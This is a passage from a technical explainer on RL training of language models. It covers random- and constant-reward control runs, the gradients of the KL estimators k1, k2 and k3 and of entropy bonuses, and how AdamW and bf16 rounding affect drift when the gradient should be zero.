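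Chen and colleagues agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping makes the policy more concentrated. A standard first-order formula predicts no change in entropy under random rewards, but entropy did change in Chen and colleagues' runs. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the formula not accounting for clipping. The two groups disagree about whether this concentration causes the gains. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, lower entropy did not by itself guarantee better accuracy. This fits Shao and colleagues' account, in which concentration helps only a model whose preferred habits are good. The Llama results are harder to reconcile with that account, because Shao and colleagues found no such habit in Llama.

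Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the accuracy of the starting model. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses that a coin flip could reward, so random rewards do it less damage. This explains well why random rewards might not harm a strong model much, but it explains less clearly why they would improve it, since the coin flip penalizes correct responses as often as it rewards them.

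### Different models, identical rewards

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by holding the responses fixed. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pre-training and one from slightly later, after five billion further tokens of more selective training data. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, then trained on both sets, with the same random rewards attached to the same responses. The experiment had 16 paired runs of 500 updates each.

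| Responses from | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set. Both models had the same number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that something in the starting model, beyond the quality of its responses, determines how random rewards affect it.

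The averages hide large differences between runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, nearly all of the average gain came from one run. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of those, so the other 15 averaged only about 0.4 points. When the later checkpoint trained on its own responses, the average gain didn't depend on a single run, since the 15 runs other than the best still gained almost 12 points on average.

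In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the math problems in the prompts with random tokens. They trained a still later checkpoint, which started at 20.5% accuracy, with 32 seeds per condition. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best run ended at 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Reporting the best of 32 runs inflates the result, because picking it requires the correct answers that the rewards were supposed to exclude. But both conditions had 32 runs, so selection alone does not explain a gap this large. The instruction evidently led the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning, which random rewards could then make more common.

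Accuracy gains in these experiments ranged from almost nothing to very large, depending on the starting checkpoint, the prompts and luck. No model was shown to lose accuracy systematically. *Mirage or Method?*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference, also traces such surprising results to the starting model. The key factor it identifies is whether the model can already solve the target problems given several attempts.

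Another suspected cause is contamination, the possibility that Qwen2.5-Math saw the test problems during pre-training and that random rewards led it to recall memorized solutions. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, but that the gains from random and other uninformative rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the model. They suggest that the newer problems were simply less like the training data. Each exam has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little. Contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on arithmetic problems they generated themselves.

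### How much was there to gain?

The size of the effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B also depends on its starting score, which was 49.4%. Shao and colleagues report these gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 points |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Random, γ = 0.5 | +21.4 points |
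| Answer placed in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 points |

The 49.4% came from the model's default prompt. When the same researchers changed only the prompt, without any training, accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 68.8%. The highest score came from a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin, which improved accuracy by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined the starting scores behind several claims of this kind, argue that RL should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

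The low starting score makes the gain weaker evidence of improved mathematical ability. But the constant-reward run started from the same score and stayed there, so the prompt alone did not produce the rise. Something in the random-reward run must have changed the model, even if the change helped no more than a good prompt would have.

Random rewards do not raise accuracy everywhere. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, describe a checker by

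$$J = 1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}.$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$. A checker that flips a fair coin accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so it has $J=0$. The survey covers two studies of learning with unreliable rewards. In one, on code generation, models did not learn at $J=0$. In the other, which used PPO, learning stopped once the rewards for half of the questions were flipped.

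A constant reward also has $J=0$. A checker that always gives 1 has a false-positive rate of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0, and a checker that always gives 0 has the reverse. $J$ measures the average signal in the reward, and neither the coin nor the constant gives right answers a higher average reward than wrong ones. The two arms differ only in the noise around the average signal.

### Which causes each arm contains

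A random-reward arm contains chance differences between advantages and whatever direction clipping gives them. A constant reward removes both at once.

| Possible cause of a change | Constant reward | Random reward | Reward under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favours some responses over others | no | no | yes |
| Chance differences between advantages | no | yes | yes |
| Clipping of nonzero advantages | no | yes, once ratios leave the range | yes, once ratios leave the range |
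| KL penalty or entropy bonus in the loss | if switched on | if switched on | if switched on |
| Optimizer, rounding or software fault | possible | possible | possible |

The constant-reward arm (γ = 0) of Shao and colleagues' experiment rules out two explanations for the rise in accuracy under random rewards. A software fault that changed the weights regardless of the reward would have appeared in this arm too, as would any optimizer effect large enough to raise accuracy. Accuracy rose only when some rewards differed, so the cause must involve nonzero advantages. This arm can't be used to determine whether clipping or luck also contributed, because neither was present in it.

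A cause shared by both arms can be stronger in one than in the other. If the loss contains a KL penalty, for example, random rewards can move the model away from the reference model, and the penalty then pulls it back. In a constant-reward run that starts at the reference model, the penalty has no such drift to correct. The difference between the two arms then includes the penalty's response to the noise as well as the noise itself.

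The ICML 2026 summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as diagnostic controls. These controls help test whether a model would have improved without a meaningful reward. They are less useful for finding drift unrelated to the reward, because training on random rewards produces reward-driven changes of its own, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points.

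## What do KL penalties and entropy bonuses do when the reward is constant?

A constant reward removes only the part of the loss that contains the advantage. A KL penalty or entropy bonus in the loss still has a gradient, and no reward gradient opposes it. Depending on its formula and where the run starts, the term may keep the model unchanged, pull it back to the reference model, flatten its output distribution or only add noise.

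### The gradient of GRPO's KL penalty

GRPO estimates the KL divergence at each sampled token as $x-\log x-1$, where $x=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Practitioners call this estimator k3, after a note by John Schulman that compares it with k1 and k2.

The reference model is frozen, so $x$ changes only through the policy. The gradient of $x$ is $-x\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the gradient of $-\log x$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Adding them gives

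$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{k3}=(1-x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,$$

which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. Training minimizes the loss, so the update multiplies the direction that makes the token more likely by $\beta(x-1)$. If the policy gives the token less probability than the reference model does, $x$ is above 1 and the token becomes more likely. If the policy gives it more, the token becomes less likely. Where the two models agree, $x=1$ and the gradient is exactly zero.

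A constant-reward run that starts at its reference model therefore stays there. Every token in the first batch has $x=1$, so the weights don't change, and the same holds for every later batch. A large $\beta$ makes no difference, because it multiplies a gradient of zero. Rounding can make $x$ differ slightly from 1.

Under a constant reward, a KL penalty pulls a run that starts away from the reference model back toward it. If a researcher continues training from a fine-tuned checkpoint but keeps the original base model as the reference, the penalty gradually undoes the fine-tuning. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report something similar under an ordinary reward in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its validation score peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with a KL penalty. Performance deteriorated rapidly when the base model was the reference, so they used the checkpoint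 itself instead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they give no figures for the base-model runs and the score also fell when they continued without any penalty.

TRL logs the KL divergence only if $\beta$ is nonzero, according to Hugging Face. The default is 0, so researchers who keep it have to compute the divergence separately to check a constant-reward arm for drift.

### The gradient belongs to the other divergence

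KL divergence is not symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ averages over text that the policy writes, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ averages over text that the reference model would write. The usual RL objective contains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the average value of k3 equals it. The average gradient of k3 does not. For one token sampled from the policy,

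$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=0-\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The zero is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples.

The mismatch arises because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ depends on the weights in two ways, through the log-ratio at each token and through which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it misses the second. k3 is the plain log-ratio $-\log x$ plus the term $x-1$, which is included only to reduce noise and averages to zero because each model's probabilities sum to 1. (*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) accordingly identifies k3 with a KL divergence for unnormalized distributions.) Tang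 and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the pull towards the reference model is accidental. It comes entirely from the $x-1$ term, so multiplying that term by any number $\lambda$ multiplies the average gradient by $\lambda$, even though the average value of the estimate stays correct.

(Readers who compare papers should know that Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ the reverse divergence, while most of this literature calls it the forward one.)

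In a constant-reward arm, swapping one divergence for the other affects how the policy moves more than where it ends up, since both divergences are zero only where the policy equals the reference model. Tang and Munos effectively ran such an arm on a small tabular problem, starting the policy far from the reference and applying only the penalty's gradient. k3 brought the policy closer to the reference, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When the reward varies, the swap also changes where the policy ends up. In their experiments, training with k3 settled at a different policy from the one that optimizes the stated objective.

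For responses of many tokens, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that k3 in the loss minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ for each next token, but only after prefixes that the policy writes. If the policy has stopped opening solutions in a certain way, the penalty can't directly correct how the policy would continue from that opening until the policy uses it again.

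This may help explain a measurement by Huang and colleagues. After 100 steps of continued training, raising $\beta$ sharply reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ but had much less effect on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. They attribute the gap to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which hardly penalizes a policy for abandoning text that the reference model would write. But their main runs used k3, whose gradient at each token is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The same gap could arise because k3 is applied only to prefixes that the policy itself generates.

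### k1 in the loss adds noise and no pull

k1 is the log-ratio alone, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is the most direct estimate of the divergence, and it makes a useless penalty when a program differentiates it. The reference model's probability is a constant, so it drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{k1}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

Minimizing $\beta\cdot\mathrm{k1}$ is the same as running REINFORCE without a baseline on a constant reward of $-\beta$. The gradient is zero only on average, so sampling noise moves the policy in a random walk. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes this random walk, but the penalty brings it back.

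k2 is half the squared log-ratio, and its gradient is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. For a single token this averages to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the divergence in the objective. Oddly, k2 is the only one of the three whose value is biased and the only one whose gradient is right.

Suppose the policy with two responses, "yes" and "no", assigns probability 0.8 to "yes", and the reference model assigns it 0.9. With $\beta=1$, the updates differ in how they change the weight $\theta$, as follows, where a positive number makes "yes" more likely.

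| Estimator in the loss | Push after sampling "yes" | Push after sampling "no" | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| k2 | +0.024 | +0.555 | +0.130 |
| k3 | +0.025 | +0.400 | +0.100 |

With k2 and k3, either sample moves the policy towards the reference, whereas with k1 the direction depends on which response is sampled. If the policy already matches the reference, outputting "yes" with probability 0.9, the pushes from k2 and k3 are zero, but k1 still gives −0.1 or +0.9. A constant-reward arm with k1 in the loss therefore moves even when it starts at its reference model.

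Tang and Munos saw this in their reward-free runs, where the divergence from the reference grew over time under k1. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with correct-answer rewards and k1 in the loss at weights from 0.05 to 1. If k1 adds only noise, these runs should resemble runs without a penalty. The stable ones did, but others became unstable, including three of the four Llama runs. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise caused the instability. Because the reward was also changing these models, a constant-reward arm would have been a cleaner test.

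Making several updates on one batch makes k1 worse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that all three gradients become biased once the samples come from an older copy of the policy. Minimizing k1 lowers the probability of whatever the older policy sampled, so once the current policy has moved at all, k1 on average pushes it further away from the older one. k3 no longer estimates a KL divergence in this case, because it does so only on tokens sampled from the policy itself (PyTorch documentation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*), but its gradient is still zero wherever the policy and the reference model agree.

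k3 has a weakness of its own when the policy is far from the reference. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, then $x=500$ and k3 multiplies the gradient by 499, where k2 multiplies it by about 6.2. The policy samples such a token once in a thousand times, so the pull arrives in rare, violent steps. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes with k3 and smooth training with k2. Those experiments concern language models that generate text by diffusion and compute the estimate over whole responses, which makes extreme ratios more likely than in GRPO's token-by-token version.

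The training library verl guards against extreme values by capping k3 at 10. k3 reaches the cap at $x\approx 13.6$, and beyond that point its gradient is zero. If a token is more than about 13.6 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the penalty therefore doesn't push its probability back up when the policy samples it. verl also offers k3+, which keeps k3's value but uses k2's gradient, which the cap doesn't affect. The choice between k3 and k3+ can thus change how fast a constant-reward run that starts away from its reference returns to it, or which differences from the reference remain.

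### A penalty inside the reward is no longer small

If the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before comparing the group, the rewards are constant only while all the rollouts have the same penalty. Take a task reward of 1 for every response, $\beta=0.001$, and four rollouts whose estimated KL divergences, added up over their tokens, are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The rewards become

$$0.9992,\quad 0.9990,\quad 0.9988,\quad 0.9990.$$

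The mean is 0.9990 and the standard deviation is about 0.00014, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. verl divides by the sample standard deviation, which gives ±1.22 instead of ±1.41. Rewards within 0.0002 of their mean therefore produce advantages as large as those from right and wrong answers.

Lowering $\beta$ hardly helps. If $K_i$ is the rollout's KL estimate, $\bar K$ the group's mean and $\sigma_K$ the standard deviation, the constant task reward cancels and

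$$A_i=-\frac{\beta\,(K_i-\bar K)}{\beta\,\sigma_K+\varepsilon}.$$

$\beta$ also cancels as long as $\beta\sigma_K$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the first rollout's advantage falls only when $\beta$ is very small.

| β | Advantage of the rollout with the lowest KL |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 |
| 0.001 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 1.32 |
| 0.00001 | 0.83 |
| 0.000001 | 0.18 |

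The same penalties have almost no effect in a group with right and wrong answers. If the task rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a difference of 0.0002 in the penalty changes an advantage by about 0.0004. The same difference has about 3,500 times that effect in the constant-reward arm. A researcher who subtracts the control's drift from the change in the treatment arm would therefore subtract far too much. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalties keep their original scale, and the advantages in the constant-reward example are +0.0002, 0, −0.0002 and 0.

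*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reaches a compatible result for RL with the KL penalty included in the reward. Its upper bound on the size of the gradient depends on how much the KL-adjusted reward varies, so a constant task reward doesn't guarantee a small gradient.

Response length can affect the advantages this way, because a KL penalty summed over tokens tends to grow with the number of tokens. The four KL values above could come from responses of 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,000 tokens that all diverge from the reference model by 0.001 per token. GRPO would then reinforce the shortest response and suppress the longest, and the model's answers could get shorter even though the reward is supposedly constant. Huang and colleagues say that reasoning runs often put the KL penalty in the loss to avoid penalizing length.

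Sampling noise in the KL estimate adds to the differences in reward. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the simple sampled estimate is very noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Two rollouts with the same task reward can therefore get different total rewards just because one happens to contain tokens that the policy slightly favours relative to the reference model. If the policy starts as the reference model, every log-ratio is initially zero and the rewards are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding differences between the two models' log-probabilities may be enough to make the rewards differ.

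### Which estimator goes with which place

The estimators behave differently when the KL penalty is in the reward rather than the loss. Training code does not differentiate the reward, so the penalty acts by making penalized samples less likely. Shah and colleagues show that with k1, this gives the correct gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ on average.

With k3 in the reward, the average gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Close to the reference model the two terms nearly cancel, so there is hardly any pull towards it. If the policy says "yes" with probability 0.8 and the reference with probability 0.9, the correct push towards "yes" is 0.130, but the second term removes 0.100 of it and leaves 0.030. Further away, the push can have the wrong sign. If the policy says "yes" with probability 0.99, the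 penalty should lower that probability towards 0.9, but it raises it instead, with a push of about 0.066. This happens because k3 is positive whether the policy has made a token too common or too rare. Here "no" is ten times too rare, so sampling it incurs a large penalty, which makes it rarer still.

Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations on the MATH dataset using RLOO.

| Estimator and place | Average effect under a constant reward | Movement from a start at the reference | What happened with correct-answer rewards |
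|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | none | random walk | often unstable |
| k3 in the loss | pull to the reference | none | stable |
| k1 in the reward | pull to the reference | none | stable |
| k3 in the reward | weak pull, or a push away | none | partial or complete collapse |

The second and third columns assume exact arithmetic and one update per batch.

k1 in the reward gave the best models. With Qwen2.5-7B and $\beta=0.05$, it beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on average on mathematics and by 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. Shah and colleagues recommend correct-gradient configurations of this kind as the default. The advice is awkward for anyone who wants a constant-reward arm under GRPO, because it moves the penalty to the place where group normalization inflates it. Their experiments do not show how much this matters. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation,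 and neither does Dr. GRPO, which they used for asynchronous training.

An adaptive penalty can make the two arms differ further. verl has a controller that lowers $\beta$ when the measured divergence is below a target and raises it when the divergence is above. In a constant-reward arm that stays at its reference policy, the divergence is always below the target. With 1,000 steps counted per update and a horizon of 10,000, the controller lowers $\beta$ by 2% at each update, leaving less than 1% of its original value after 250 updates. The treatment arm moves away from the reference, so it may keep a substantial penalty throughout.

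### The entropy bonus moves the model from the first step

Unlike k3, an entropy bonus generally has a nonzero gradient at the starting checkpoint. For the policy that says "yes" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the entropy is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta}=-p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logarithm is positive when "yes" is the more likely response, so the bonus pushes $\theta$ down; it pushes $\theta$ up when "no" is more likely. The push is zero only at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.9$ the derivative is about −0.198, so a bonus of weight $\alpha$ lowers $\theta$ by about 0.198α times the learning rate. The derivative nearly vanishes when the policy is almost certain, falling in magnitude to −0.045 at $p=0.99$ and −0.007 at $p=0.999$. The bonus therefore acts mainly on tokens where the policy is already uncertain.

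With more tokens the same rule holds in a more general form. The derivative with respect to the logit of token $a$ (the number that the model computes for the token before turning its outputs into probabilities) is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=\pi_a\,(-\log\pi_a-H).$$

The entropy bonus raises the logits of tokens that are more surprising than average and lowers the others. verl computes the entropy over the whole vocabulary at each position, so the effect there does not depend on which token the policy sampled. The effect is systematic, so averaging over more rollouts does not remove it.

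Left alone, it ends in gibberish. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the best policy for a reward $r$ plus an entropy bonus, which is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. With a constant reward this is the same number for every response, so the optimum is the uniform distribution. An equivalent way to see it comes from *Will it Blend?* (2018), which notes that an entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

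$$H(\pi_\theta)=\log V-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

The bonus is thus a penalty whose reference model picks every token at random, and no sensible training run starts at that reference.

A real run would stop long before the policy became uniform, but small changes per token add up over a long response. If flattening gives each token an extra 0.1% chance of being a damaging mistake, a 1,000-token response has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Accuracy in a constant-reward arm with an entropy bonus could therefore fall noticeably even if average entropy rises only a little. The same bonus may do less harm in the treatment arm, where the reward discourages such mistakes.

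### Where the two terms balance

With a KL penalty and an entropy bonus in the same loss, the reference model and the uniform distribution both pull on the policy. The balance point has a simple formula. Under a constant reward, the exact objective is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\alpha H(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\big[\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-(\alpha+\beta)\log\pi(y)\big],$$

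where $y$ runs over all responses. To maximize it while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-(\alpha+\beta)\big(\log\pi(y)+1\big)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses the same steps for the KL penalty without the entropy bonus and finds an optimum proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R(y)$ is the reward. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites that objective as $-\beta$ times the KL divergence from this optimum, plus a constant. A constant $R$ multiplies every response's weight by the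 same factor, so the optimum is the reference model, which agrees with the formula above for $\alpha=0$.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent is ½ and the odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the policy ends at 0.75 and 0.25. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\beta$, it ends at about 0.88 and 0.12. The final policy depends on the weights only through their ratio, so a constant-reward run with both weights at 0.001 moves toward the same policy as one with both at 0.1, though probably more slowly. Without a KL penalty, the exponent is 0 for any positive $\alpha$, and the policy moves toward uniform. TRL sets $\beta$ to 0 by default, so if a user adds an entropy bonus and changes nothing else, the control run has no KL penalty to oppose that move.

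Some recipes reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals, an option Huang and colleagues include in their method. With a KL penalty alone, a reset changes nothing in a constant-reward arm that has stayed at its reference. With an entropy bonus as well, each reset moves the balance point closer to uniform, so the penalty only slows the drift to uniformity. If the policy reaches the balance point each time and $\alpha=\beta$, the probability of the more likely response goes from 0.9 to 0.75, then to about 0.63, then to 0.57.

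Implementations reach the formula's balance point only approximately, partly because of the gradients described above. In the two-response example with $\alpha=\beta$, using k2 in the loss leads to the formula's value of 0.75. k3 follows the gradient of the other KL divergence, which balances the entropy bonus at about 0.71. k1 has zero gradient on average, so the entropy bonus moves the policy to 0.5.

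The formula also applies to whole responses, whereas training libraries apply both terms token by token. Suppose the reference model starts a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. A has only one possible continuation, and B has four equally likely ones. The exact optimum for $\alpha=\beta$ weights each complete response by the square root of its probability, which gives A a weight of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ and B a total weight of $4\sqrt{0.125}\approx1.41$. B should therefore become twice as likely as A because it has more possible continuations. A token-level loss leaves both at 0.5, since the choice between A and B is already uniform and so is the choice after B. The general cause, described by Tang and Munos, is that token-level losses ignore how one token affects the divergence at later tokens.

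### Other terms in the loss

Whether any other term survives a constant reward depends on whether the advantage multiplies it. In some newer algorithms it does. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace clipping with a smooth penalty on the distance from the policy that sampled the batch. For each token the penalty is

$$\frac{|A|}{2\delta}\,\mu\,(\rho-1)^2,$$

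where $\mu$ is the token's probability under the sampling policy, $\rho$ the probability ratio and $\delta$ a threshold. Yao and colleagues include the factor $|A|$ so that the size of the rewards doesn't shift the point at which the penalty stops an update. It also makes the penalty vanish when $A=0$. The older method that they build on, Simple Policy Optimization, has the same factor. A constant-reward arm of either algorithm contains no regularization from this source.

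verl's KL-Cov loss behaves differently. It penalizes a small share of tokens, chosen because their advantages and log-probabilities vary together most strongly, for departing from the policy that sampled them. With all advantages at zero every token ties for selection, but the code still selects at least one, in effect arbitrarily. The penalty on that token is the absolute difference between its current and old log-probabilities, and the advantage does not multiply it. It does nothing until the policy has moved from the one that sampled the batch. After that, its gradient has full strength however small the move was, even if only rounding caused it.

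Mixture-of-experts models often carry a load-balancing loss. In such a model a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts, and the extra loss discourages it from overusing some of them. A common form is

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. If all the shares are equal, the sum is 1 whatever the router's probabilities are, and the gradient is zero. If one expert gets 40% of the tokens and three others get 20% each, the gradient lowers the router's preference for the busy one. The reward appears nowhere in this formula. Prompts from a narrow subject may use the experts unevenly, so the router can change during a constant-reward run, and the text that the model writes can change with it.

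PPO-style algorithms also train a critic to predict the reward. The critic's loss stays above zero until its predictions match the constant, and if the critic shares weights with the policy, training it also changes the policy. GRPO has no critic, so it doesn't have this effect.

An auxiliary supervised loss is the most likely of these terms to improve the model. Some recipes add one to keep the model close to good demonstrations or to preserve general abilities. For a demonstration $y^*$, the loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*)$. Minimizing it raises the probability of $y^*$, and its gradient generally persists while that probability is below 1. If the demonstrations are worked solutions to math problems, the constant-reward arm may well get better at mathematics even though the reward contributes nothing.

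## Can the optimizer or rounding errors move the model when the gradient should be zero?

When the loss contains none of these extra terms, a constant reward in theory gives every weight a gradient of exactly zero. In practice, training software computes with limited precision, so rounding errors can make the gradient slightly different from zero. The software also passes the gradient through an optimizer, which uses earlier gradients and rescales each step. If the gradient is exactly zero, only weight decay and leftover momentum can move the weights. But the usual optimizer can turn a gradient of one millionth into a step almost as large as one in ordinary training.

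### What AdamW does with a zero gradient

Most RL runs on language models use the optimizer AdamW. For each weight $w$ it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients $g$, called the momentum, and a running average $v$ of their squares:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

The update is

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},$$

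where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects for the fact that both averages start at zero. PyTorch's defaults are $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. (The two betas have nothing to do with the KL weight $\beta$, and this $\varepsilon$ is not the one in the advantage.)

At the start of a run, $m$ and $v$ are both zero, and gradients of exactly zero keep them there. The fraction is then $0/(0+\varepsilon)=0$, so each step only multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. With weight decay at 0, which is TRL's default, every weight keeps its exact value throughout the run.

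### Weight decay is usually too small to register

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay of 0.01 for its GRPO-style runs. With these settings, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-10^{-8}$ at each step. In exact arithmetic, 1,000 steps would shrink the weights by about 0.001%.

Real weights don't shrink even that much. In most training programs, the optimizer updates master weights stored as 32-bit numbers (float32), and the program rounds a copy of them to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 (bf16) to generate text. Neighboring float32 numbers differ by between 0.6 and 1.2 parts in ten million. A change smaller than half that gap, which is at least $3\times10^{-8}$ in relative terms, rounds back to the old value. A decay of $10^{-8}$ is below this limit, so the weight stays the same through all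 1,000 steps. This follows directly from the number format, but nobody seems to have checked it in a training run.

A stronger weight decay does change the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes the standard formulation as multiplying each weight by 1 minus 0.1 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, each step reduces a weight by a fraction of $10^{-7}$, which is large enough to change a float32 value, and 1,000 steps shrink the master weights by roughly 0.01%.

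Even if weight decay changes the master weights, the model would write the same text until their bf16 copies change. Neighboring bf16 values lie 0.4% to 0.8% apart. As Gao and Gao point out, the master weights start exactly on bf16 values, so a weight has to move by at least 0.2% before its bf16 copy changes. At $10^{-7}$ per step, that takes about 20,000 steps. The constant-reward run of Shao, Li and colleagues made 2,000 updates at half the learning rate assumed here, so weight decay of any usual strength could not have changed the bf16 model.

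Some programs save memory by storing the weights only in bf16. Rounding then discards most ordinary updates along with the weight decay. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the threshold below which a change is lost at about 1/256 of the weight's size. A typical weight in the models they examined is 0.01 to 0.02, so its threshold is roughly 40 to 80 times a step of $10^{-6}$. Steps this small eventually add up to a visible change if the program keeps float32 master weights, but they never do with bf16 weights alone.

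Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, saw this effect when they rewarded a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for writing shorter responses. With bf16 weights, the model failed to learn the task at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but succeeded at $10^{-5}$. A constant-reward arm with bf16-only weights can therefore look stable because the format can't record small drift, which makes it weak evidence that a run with float32 master weights would also be stable.

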